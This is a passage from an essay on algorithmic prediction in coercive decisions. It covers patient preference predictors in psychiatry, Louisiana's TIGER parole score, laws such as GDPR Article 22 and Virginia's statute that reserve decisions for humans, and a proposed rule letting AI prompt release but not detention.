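It would help to have several assessors independently watch the same recorded interviews. Researchers could then check whether the tool disagrees with the assessors more often than they disagree with each other. Even a good result would show only that the tool is about as consistent as a human assessor. Retesting the same tool shows even less. The models in the Turkish study gave the same answer at least 94% of the time when asked again a month later, but they could have been repeating the same errors.

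### Preference predictors

If a patient can't decide, someone else must decide for her. Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order of priority. Decision-makers should first follow any instructions she gave while she had capacity. Without such instructions, they should use her values and past choices to work out what she would have wanted. If they know nothing about these, they should do what is best for her. English law combines these considerations in a single judgment of her best interests, which must take account of her past and present wishes.

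Relatives often misjudge what a patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives correctly predicted a patient's choices in hypothetical situations about two-thirds of the time. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical way to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and link the answers to facts such as age, sex and religion. A hospital could then base its prediction on the answers of people similar to the patient. The prediction could inform a discussion with the family, or serve as a default that the family could reject, perhaps only for a compelling reason.

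Critics objected that a patient might not share the values of people like her. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on a person's own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. The paper imagines a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding. Most young women might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

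The first tests have had modest results. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez et al.) used GPT-4, now an old model, to predict choices by 50 synthetic patients based on real cancer patients' answers. GPT-4 was also right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Neither study tested a model trained on a person's emails and posts.

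In a more impressive result from outside medicine, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The models predicted the participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But it is easier to ask people for their opinion on immigration policy than to ask whether they would accept forced medication during a first psychosis.

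Preference predictors are also hard to validate, because the patients they are meant for cannot confirm the predictions. Researchers instead ask healthy people about imaginary situations, or ask patients after they recover. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (2025), a researcher planning tests with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, can verify predictions only for patients who survive and can later say whether the model was right. He eventually wants the model to be right about two-thirds of the time, which is no better than relatives did in the 2006 review. As of 2025, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor for routine care, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*.

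### The argument for prediction

The case for these tools has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a patient can't decide, others should choose the treatment she would have chosen.
2. Relatives often get this wrong, and some patients have no relatives.
3. A predictor would get it right at least as often.
4. Doctors who use a predictor would therefore more often give patients the treatment they would have chosen.

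This is a fairly strong argument for an unconscious patient with no family, because someone has to choose for her and any evidence about her wishes is better than none. The third premise is still uncertain, since a tool that predicts patients' wishes about resuscitation better than relatives do might do worse on other treatments.

One objection to relying on predictions is that, however accurate they are, the person has never authorised anyone to act on them. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive (written instructions for future care) is "performative, not merely evidentiary". By writing one, a person exercises her right to decide, much as she does when she signs a consent form. Supporters of prediction can accept this and still use predictions where there is no directive, but then they can't claim that following a prediction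 gives her the same control as following her instructions.

It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say that it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse intravenous drugs. This approach is reasonable for an unconscious patient with an infection. In psychiatry, though, someone would have to decide which of a patient's objections reflect her own values and which come from her illness, and she and her doctors often disagree about that.

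A prediction of what a patient would want can be out of date because preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Relatives' judgments and written directives can be out of date for the same reason. A model trained mostly on a patient's ten-year-old emails could be very good at predicting what she would have wanted ten years ago but miss how her preferences have changed since.

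Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's writing contains a clear statement about treatment, doctors should read it, and that if it doesn't, the model relies on patterns from other people's writing while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani suggests using AI to find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and context. This seems better for most disputes because a relative can point out, for example, that the patient was joking, whereas nobody can tell which email produced a probability. However, a predictor might detect a preference that shows only in many small choices and that a search could miss.

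The most serious danger is that a hospital will use a prediction to silence a patient who is objecting now. The 2024 proposal starts with a patient who can't communicate. A psychiatric patient who refuses medication is usually awake and talking, so applying the argument to her requires the further premise that what she would want when well outweighs what she wants today. That is sometimes true, but a prediction written in her own style makes it easy for staff to treat her actual words as a symptom. English law requires decision-makers to consider the present wishes of someone who lacks capacity and to encourage her to take part in the decision.

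### Advance directives and supported decisions

A patient who is well can use a psychiatric advance directive to say what she wants during a crisis, including which drugs she prefers, whom to contact and who should make decisions for her. SAMHSA's *Legal Tools Throughout the Behavioral Health Care Continuum* (2026) reports that at least 25 American states have laws specifically for these directives. Many states add a "Ulysses clause", under which the patient can't revoke the directive until she regains capacity.

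A psychiatric directive is often better informed than one about end-of-life care, because the patient may have been through several episodes and know which drugs helped. In a 2023 review cited by SAMHSA, only 0.3% of patients refused all medication, although doctors worry that patients will refuse all treatment. Research also links these directives to less coercion.

In states with psychiatric directive laws, a commitment order can supersede a directive. In Hargrave v. Vermont (2003), a federal appeals court struck down a law that let the state override the advance refusals of committed psychiatric patients, but other federal circuits have not made similar rulings. Few patients write a directive, and staff may not know when one exists. Earp and colleagues argue for developing predictors partly because of this kind of poor uptake and partly because a review found no evidence that advance planning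 affects end-of-life decisions. The evidence for psychiatric directives is more encouraging, so hospitals have good reason to put more effort into them before turning to predictors.

Supported decision-making helps a patient decide for herself now. A nurse might explain a drug in simpler words, wait until she has slept, or invite a friend she trusts. The Mental Capacity Act requires all practicable steps of this kind before anyone treats her as unable to decide. Disability-rights advocates who reject capacity tests altogether want support to replace decisions made on a patient's behalf, but support is also useful to people who keep the tests. A language model could rewrite a leaflet at the patient's reading level or translate it, and a doctor could check the result.

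A predictor could also help a patient write a directive, for example by suggesting that she would prefer tablets to injections. She could correct the draft while she is well and then sign it. By signing, she would make the predicted preference her own choice, although she might accept a plausible suggestion without much thought. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project working towards this, with a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities by working through scenarios with them.

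### A refusal during mania

Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder has slept two hours a night for a week and spent most of his savings on a plan to buy a hotel. In hospital he refuses olanzapine, an antipsychotic that helped in earlier episodes. He has no advance directive. A model trained on his emails and medical notes estimates an 85% chance that he would want the drug when well.

The doctor should assess a manic patient's capacity before looking at a prediction of what he would want. Suppose the patient explains that olanzapine made him gain 15 kilos and left him too dull to teach, and that he would rather risk a longer episode than take it again. He may well be weighing the information, even though he is manic. If he has capacity, the prediction gives the doctor no reason to overrule him, and his disagreement with it doesn't show that he lacks capacity.

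Suppose instead he says that he has never been ill and that a rival bidder has poisoned the tablets. He probably can't weigh the information, so his past wishes become more important. Staff should look for the statements that the 85% is based on. An email in which he wrote "I wish they had treated me sooner" would support treatment, but he might have written in a note last spring that he would take anything except olanzapine. The doctor could then offer a different drug, which he might accept.

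If the search finds nothing so clear, the doctor has only the model's prediction of 85%. Even if the model is well calibrated, 15 of every 100 patients with this prediction would refuse the drug when well. Suppose that forcing the drug on one of these patients is four times as bad as withholding it from someone who would have wanted it. The threshold for using force is then 80%, and the prediction is above it. But no one has tested whether these models are calibrated for manic patients, so a margin of five percentage points is weak support for using force.

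The prediction is also only about whether he would want the drug, but the hospital is proposing to hold him down and inject it. When well, he might want to be given olanzapine but also want staff to spend two days trying to persuade him before they use force. Earp and colleagues' 2024 proposal includes predicting preferences about how others make the decision, but he may never have written anything about restraint to base that prediction on.

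Under the Mental Capacity Act, staff may restrain him only if they reasonably believe restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, and if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. His probable approval of the drug does not satisfy either condition. If he is dangerously exhausted and has stopped drinking, that may justify treatment whatever the model predicts. If he can safely wait, staff should keep talking to him and help him protect his savings.

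The teacher may thank the staff after he recovers, but this would not prove that they were right to use force. *Ethical dilemmas in the care of patients suffering from psychotic catatonia* (2025), by Saccaro, Privé and colleagues, describes a mute woman in Geneva whom doctors medicated without her consent after consulting an ethics committee. She was later grateful and said the medication had helped her feel safe. That is good evidence that it helped her, but the treatment had also changed the state of mind in which she judged it, and patients who stay angry may avoid follow-up, so their views may go unrecorded. The staff could ask the teacher what he wants them to do next time, including when they may use force, and help him put his answer in a directive.

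## Which decisions must be made by a human

A doctor still decides whether to inject the teacher, whatever the model predicts about him. Louisiana has taken this kind of choice away from its parole board. Since August 2024, no prisoner there can get parole without a low score from a risk tool, and the board cannot make exceptions.

ProPublica reported in April 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because the tool rated him a moderate risk.

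In a human decision, a person considers the evidence, forms a judgment, can reach any result the law allows and answers for it. In human review, a person may only check a result that someone or something else produced. A psychiatrist who interviews the woman on the ward and concludes that she should stay has made a decision, even if he also looked at her score. If he just clicks "confirm" on a screen that says "delay discharge", he has only reviewed a decision, although his name is on the order. One test is whether he could still defend the order if the score were deleted. Alexander got neither a decision nor a review, because nobody who heard his case could have changed the result.

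### Louisiana's parole score

The tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) and the state corrections department developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They used 15 years of data on what happened to more than 100,000 people after they left prison, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). The factors include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest and any earlier parole revocations. None reflects what he has done in prison to change. Parole violations count heavily, and Alexander had once violated his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out past curfew.

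LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. About 42% of people paroled in Louisiana were returning to prison within five years. On that measure, a tool that predicted that no one would return would have been right about 58% of the time, so TIGER may be a real improvement. But we can't tell from an overall accuracy figure how many people with a moderate rating would reoffend, or how many of those would hurt anyone.

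Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that it was meant to direct counselling and job training to the people most likely to return to prison. The parole board began considering the scores in 2018, as one factor among many. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) then made a low-risk rating one of five conditions for parole. A prisoner can do almost nothing to change his rating, but he can work towards the other four conditions: three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release programming, any drug treatment he needs, and a course such as literacy or job skills.

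About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high risk scores, although some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's observation that a human still makes the final decision is now true in Louisiana only for prisoners who get a hearing.

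Under the old system, the board could release a man like Alexander. In 2021 it considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER rating and a similar record. A warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and a board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong about him. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole. The 2024 law would have prevented the board from considering whether he was an exception, though one success doesn't show that the board was good at identifying exceptions.

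Human decisions in Louisiana have also become harsher. In a later analysis, ProPublica and Verite News found that the board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48% to 26%. At the old parole rate, the drop in hearings alone would account for about 515 of the 673 fewer releases, and the lower rate accounts for the rest.

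The board has been this severe even though, since August 2024, it should have been hearing only people whom the tool rates as low risk. The board's executive director says the cases are more complex because violent and sexual offenders now make up more of the prison population. Ray Soileau was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother begged the board to release him, and the assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him agreed. Four of the five members voted to release him, but the fifth thought he was a danger to his family, and her vote was enough to keep him in prison. He must wait five years to apply again. A right to a human decision would have given Alexander a hearing, but the board might still have refused to release him.

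The board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, but the law's sponsor, state senator Patrick McMath, argued that unrealistic applications were delaying the most deserving prisoners. The law could have addressed any such delays by moving prisoners with low scores up the queue, without barring everyone else.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr suggests that the law may be unconstitutional when applied to people already in prison. The U.S. Constitution forbids states to increase a punishment retroactively, and courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) avoided that problem for new offenders by abolishing parole for almost everyone whose offence came on or after August 1, 2024. Humans alone made that decision, and it leaves newer prisoners worse off than a low-risk prisoner under the scoring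 rule. In *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) report a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons.

Reform has been modest so far. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026) lists four laws the group supported in this year's session, including a re-entry programme for women and more time for prisoners to finish courses after the board conditionally grants parole. None changes the low-risk rule.

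### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Europe's best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having one body calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

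A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied on it "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. If the refusal alone had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

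The same reasoning could apply to a hospital. Suppose a regional health authority calculates the discharge scores, and doctors keep almost everyone who scores above the cut-off in hospital. The score might then count as the decision, even though a doctor signs every form.

Courts will find it hard to establish how strongly someone relies on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score or reaching the same result from the same facts. Judges in the Wisconsin bail trial agreed with the tool almost as often when they hadn't seen its recommendation, so frequent agreement is weak evidence of reliance. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but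 it may not yet know how its clients will use the score. The article suggests treating credit scores as decisions in every case, which would also be simpler for hospitals.

Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises, so a European legislature could authorise automated decisions if it included safeguards. The CJEU said these must include at least a right to human intervention, to express one's view and to challenge the decision. For decisions based on health data, the person must have given explicit consent, or the law must serve a substantial public interest. Prisons and police come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule. A law like Louisiana's would probably fail in Europe because it has none of these safeguards, rather than because it uses a score.

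In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. The wider package of amendments was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

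The UK has already loosened its rule on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Organisations may make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, but stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. A doctor who just clicks "confirm" should not count as meaningfully involved, but it is less clear whether one who reads the file for two minutes and always agrees would count.

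Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It probably wouldn't have helped Alexander, because the Act allows tools that predict reoffending if they don't rely solely on profiling, though it classes them as high-risk. The ban also does not cover predictions that a patient will harm herself, because self-harm is not a crime.

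Virginia's statute comes closest to requiring a human decision. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), the judge or other responsible official must make decisions on pretrial detention, sentencing, parole and several other matters. Its sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said human judgment "must remain central" where liberty is at stake (WVTF, *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025).

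Earlier drafts in the Virginia General Assembly were weaker. One barred only the use of a tool's output as the "sole basis" for a decision. Louisiana could have satisfied that wording by pointing out that the score is one of five conditions. Another draft defined human oversight as a qualified person who "reviews and approves" the tool's output, which describes reviewing rather than deciding. The enacted text requires the responsible person to decide. Under it, Alexander could have argued that cancelling his hearing was a decision related to parole and that no official had made it. A state might answer that the legislature had made it for everyone. The statute also sets no limit on how much weight a judge may give a score, so a judge who follows the tool every time may still comply.

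In India, the Kerala High Court's 2025 policy bars judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. This goes further than Virginia's rule because it restricts how judges form their views. It is also harder to enforce, because nobody can easily tell whether a judge consulted a chatbot before writing an opinion.

### Answerability and equal standing

Many people want humans to make decisions like these. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans each to consider one of four types of automated decision: prison sentences, hiring, mortgages or medical insurance. Participants significantly preferred a human decision in three of the four, often because a person can understand context and consider things that are hard to quantify. But this preference doesn't by itself justify requiring a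 human decision, particularly if participants overestimate how well judges and doctors decide.

A common justification for requiring a human decision is that someone must answer for taking away a person's liberty. Alexander had nobody to ask about his rating. The parole board could not change it, the corrections department did not respond to ProPublica's questions about the tool that produced it, and one of the tool's creators said the tool was never meant to be used this way.

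Defenders of the law can reply that legislators answer for it and are easier to hold to account than a three-member panel, because they voted in public and voters can remove them. Human decision-makers also answer for less than people often assume, since American defendants generally can't sue a judge over a ruling and juries don't give reasons. This is a good reply, but answering for a rule is different from answering for its application to a particular man. A legislator can defend keeping moderate-risk prisoners in prison without having to explain why a nearly blind man in a wheelchair should be one of them.

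Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, and a doctor who signs a commitment order could become psychotic and be committed. A machine can never be in that position. The argument would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

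The obvious objection is that the roles seldom reverse in practice. A parole board member who spent her career in law enforcement is very unlikely to apply for parole, so the possibility may do little to make her careful or sympathetic. A prisoner might reasonably prefer being released by a machine to being kept in prison by a fellow citizen. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the equal standing of the two people matters whatever its effect on the result. But if the human decision is meant to protect the prisoner's standing, it is odd to insist on it when he doesn't want it. Their argument is much stronger against a machine that detains people than against one that releases them.

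### A policy choice inside a score

The threshold for coercion depends on how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, which data can't settle. Humans could choose the threshold once and let software apply it, so this doesn't mean that a human must decide each case, as some people conclude. A single public threshold might be fairer than letting each doctor apply her own, which patients never see.

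The people with authority to set the risk threshold have to do so openly. Louisiana's legislature required a "low-risk" rating from a validated tool but left approval of the tool to the head of the corrections department. The line between low and moderate risk determines who can seek parole. If officials moved it by a few points, hundreds of prisoners could gain or lose a hearing without a legislative vote.

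US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a more drastic change in 2017. Its Risk Classification Assessment, which scores the danger to the public and likelihood of absconding of people it arrests, could originally recommend either detention or release. ICE altered the tool so that it stopped recommending release, Reuters reported in 2018. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, the agency's New York office released about 47% of the people the tool rated as low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3% over roughly the next two years.

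The government had decided to detain more people, although the people arrested had not become 16 times as dangerous. The software presented this policy as an assessment of each person. The change in software can't explain the whole fall in releases, because officers were also under pressure to detain. But an officer or lawyer who saw a recommendation to detain could not tell from it alone whether it was based on anything about the person.

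An officer made the final decision in all of these cases, so the agency could truthfully say that humans were in charge. A federal judge in New York nevertheless ordered the office in 2020 to stop denying release under a blanket policy and consider people individually. To check whether a tool has been changed so that it never recommends release, an outside auditor could simply enter the details of an invented person with no criminal record, strong family ties and a fixed address. If the tool doesn't recommend release even for that person, its recommendation to detain gives officers no information about the person whose case they are deciding.

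### Mercy and facts nobody foresaw

A rule covers only the facts that the people who wrote it thought of. None of the factors ProPublica lists for TIGER concerns a prisoner's health, although blindness might make another drug offence less likely. Even if Alexander's risk were moderate, a board might release him out of mercy, because he is old and ill and his daughter had prepared a room for him. A more accurate tool would not settle whether to show mercy, because it would only predict his risk better.

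Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that a judge with this discretion can use facts the tool never receives, such as an expression of remorse, but is also open to what they call noise, including fatigue and a defendant's manner in court. The discretion that saved Allen also allows one board member to reject an applicant on little more than instinct. Discretion can also be applied unequally. In Virginia, judges showed more leniency to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score.

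A legislature could write some kinds of mercy into the rule, for example by exempting prisoners over 65 or those with a severe disability. This would treat similar people alike and would have helped Alexander at once, but it would not help a prisoner aged 64, or one whose only child has just lost her other parent. No list of exemptions will cover every case, so someone needs the power to depart from the rule. The legislature could allow departures only in the person's favour, which would prevent a tired or prejudiced official from detaining someone the rule would release. Officials could still show leniency unequally, so an agency would have to monitor who receives it.

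### Huq's case for a machine decision

The law professor Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a right is weak. Its supporters usually say that human decisions are more accurate, let people take part or come with reasons. Huq doubts that human decision-makers reliably provide any of these. People can't always identify the true causes of their own decisions, and a biased official is harder to test and correct than a biased program. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Besides being calibrated in the statistical sense, the machine would have to respect due process, privacy and equality.

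Leaving a decision to a human who is less accurate than an AI tool can harm people. Suppose a hospital assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would seriously harm someone if released. If the doctors decide, the hospital will detain 200 patients, including 50 of the dangerous ones. If it follows the tool, it will also detain 200, including 65 of the dangerous ones. Leaving the decision to the doctors therefore means that 15 more people will suffer serious harm and 15 more harmless patients will lose their liberty. Anyone who defends a right to a human decision needs to be able to justify this to both groups.

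These figures are based on the assumption that the tool is better, but comparisons between tools and judges have had mixed results, and there is hardly any direct evidence for civil commitment. Keeping a human in charge might make decisions much worse, or it might make them better, and a hospital can't know which without comparing its own doctors with the tool.

The right Huq proposes also depends on agencies testing their tools properly, which the Dutch probation service and Canada's prison service both failed to do. A prisoner can ask for a hearing himself, but he cannot carry out a validation study. Huq's argument becomes more persuasive as testing improves, and it is already persuasive against the assumption that human decisions are automatically good. It doesn't rebut the objection from equal standing, which would apply even to a perfectly tested machine.

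### Letting AI release but not detain

Most of the reasons for requiring a human decision concern protecting the person facing coercion. This suggests an asymmetric rule: an AI system may prompt a release or an earlier review on its own, but only a human may start or extend coercion. The system could move the woman's hearing forward by a month if her score was low. It could also call a doctor to see her if her score was high, but it could not keep her locked in on that basis.

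Louisiana has used TIGER scores both to support release and to block it. A low score helped Andrew Hundley become the first person in the state to win parole after a life sentence for a crime committed as a juvenile. He left prison in 2016 after 19 years and now runs Parole Project. LSU reports that law students also used low scores to argue for their clients' release. The older tool had rated most prisoners as medium risk, which did little to help show that a particular prisoner was safe. The 2024 law is almost the exact reverse of the asymmetric rule, because a moderate score blocks release by itself, while a prisoner with a low score still needs a unanimous vote.

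The evidence fits the rule fairly well. Tools that predict violence have been better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones, and hospitals can learn more easily from mistaken releases than from mistaken detentions.

The rule should define "extend" to include refusing or delaying a person's chance of release. Otherwise it would achieve little. Louisiana could claim that it never extended Alexander's imprisonment, since a judge had already sentenced him to 20 years, and ICE could say that removing a recommendation did not detain anyone.

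Even helpful prompts for early review can disadvantage the people who don't get them. If a board that can hold 100 hearings a month starts taking low-risk prisoners first, everyone else waits longer, although no software has made a decision against them. (Louisiana's Act 11 requires the board to schedule hearings in order of application where feasible.) A doctor may also notice that a patient hasn't received an early-review notice and conclude that she must be dangerous. A fixed maximum wait for everyone would prevent the worst delays, but it wouldn't stop the doctor from drawing that conclusion.

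Releasing detained patients earlier would put other people at risk. Suppose a hospital's tool rates 300 detained patients as low risk, and 3% of them would seriously harm someone within six months of going home. If those harms are spread evenly over the six months, releasing all 300 patients 30 days early would add about 1.5 harms and give the patients 9,000 more days of liberty, which is about 16 years for each additional harm.

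If the tool only prompts a review, a doctor might decide to keep 30 of the 300 in hospital. If her choices prevent a third of the harms, the early releases would add one harm and 8,100 days of liberty, or about 22 years of liberty per harm. If she chooses no better than chance, the ratio would stay at 16 years, even though 30 people would have been kept in hospital.

The woman's brother could object that he deserves an answer too. If software releases her and she attacks him, nobody can explain to him why she was free. This is a good reason to have a human decide whenever the file identifies someone in danger, and to warn that person before the patient leaves. The reason is weaker for patients who threaten nobody in particular. By law, an emergency hold already ends automatically after 72 hours unless someone takes further action, even if nobody has judged the patient safe.

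Requiring a human to make the decision causes delay in emergencies. If a sensor detects that a patient has a knife, the software can sound an alarm and a nurse can act immediately, so on a well-staffed ward the delay may be a minute or less. At a remote clinic with one person on duty, it could be much longer, and someone could die. A hospital might want an exception that lets the software lock a door for a few minutes until a person arrives. The exception would need a short time limit that the software cannot renew, because busy staff would be tempted to leave the door locked until morning.

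The same problem arises when a hold is about to expire at three in the morning and the score is high. Under the asymmetric rule, the woman goes home unless a doctor examines her and finds legal grounds to keep her. The hospital would therefore have to pay for a doctor to be available at night.
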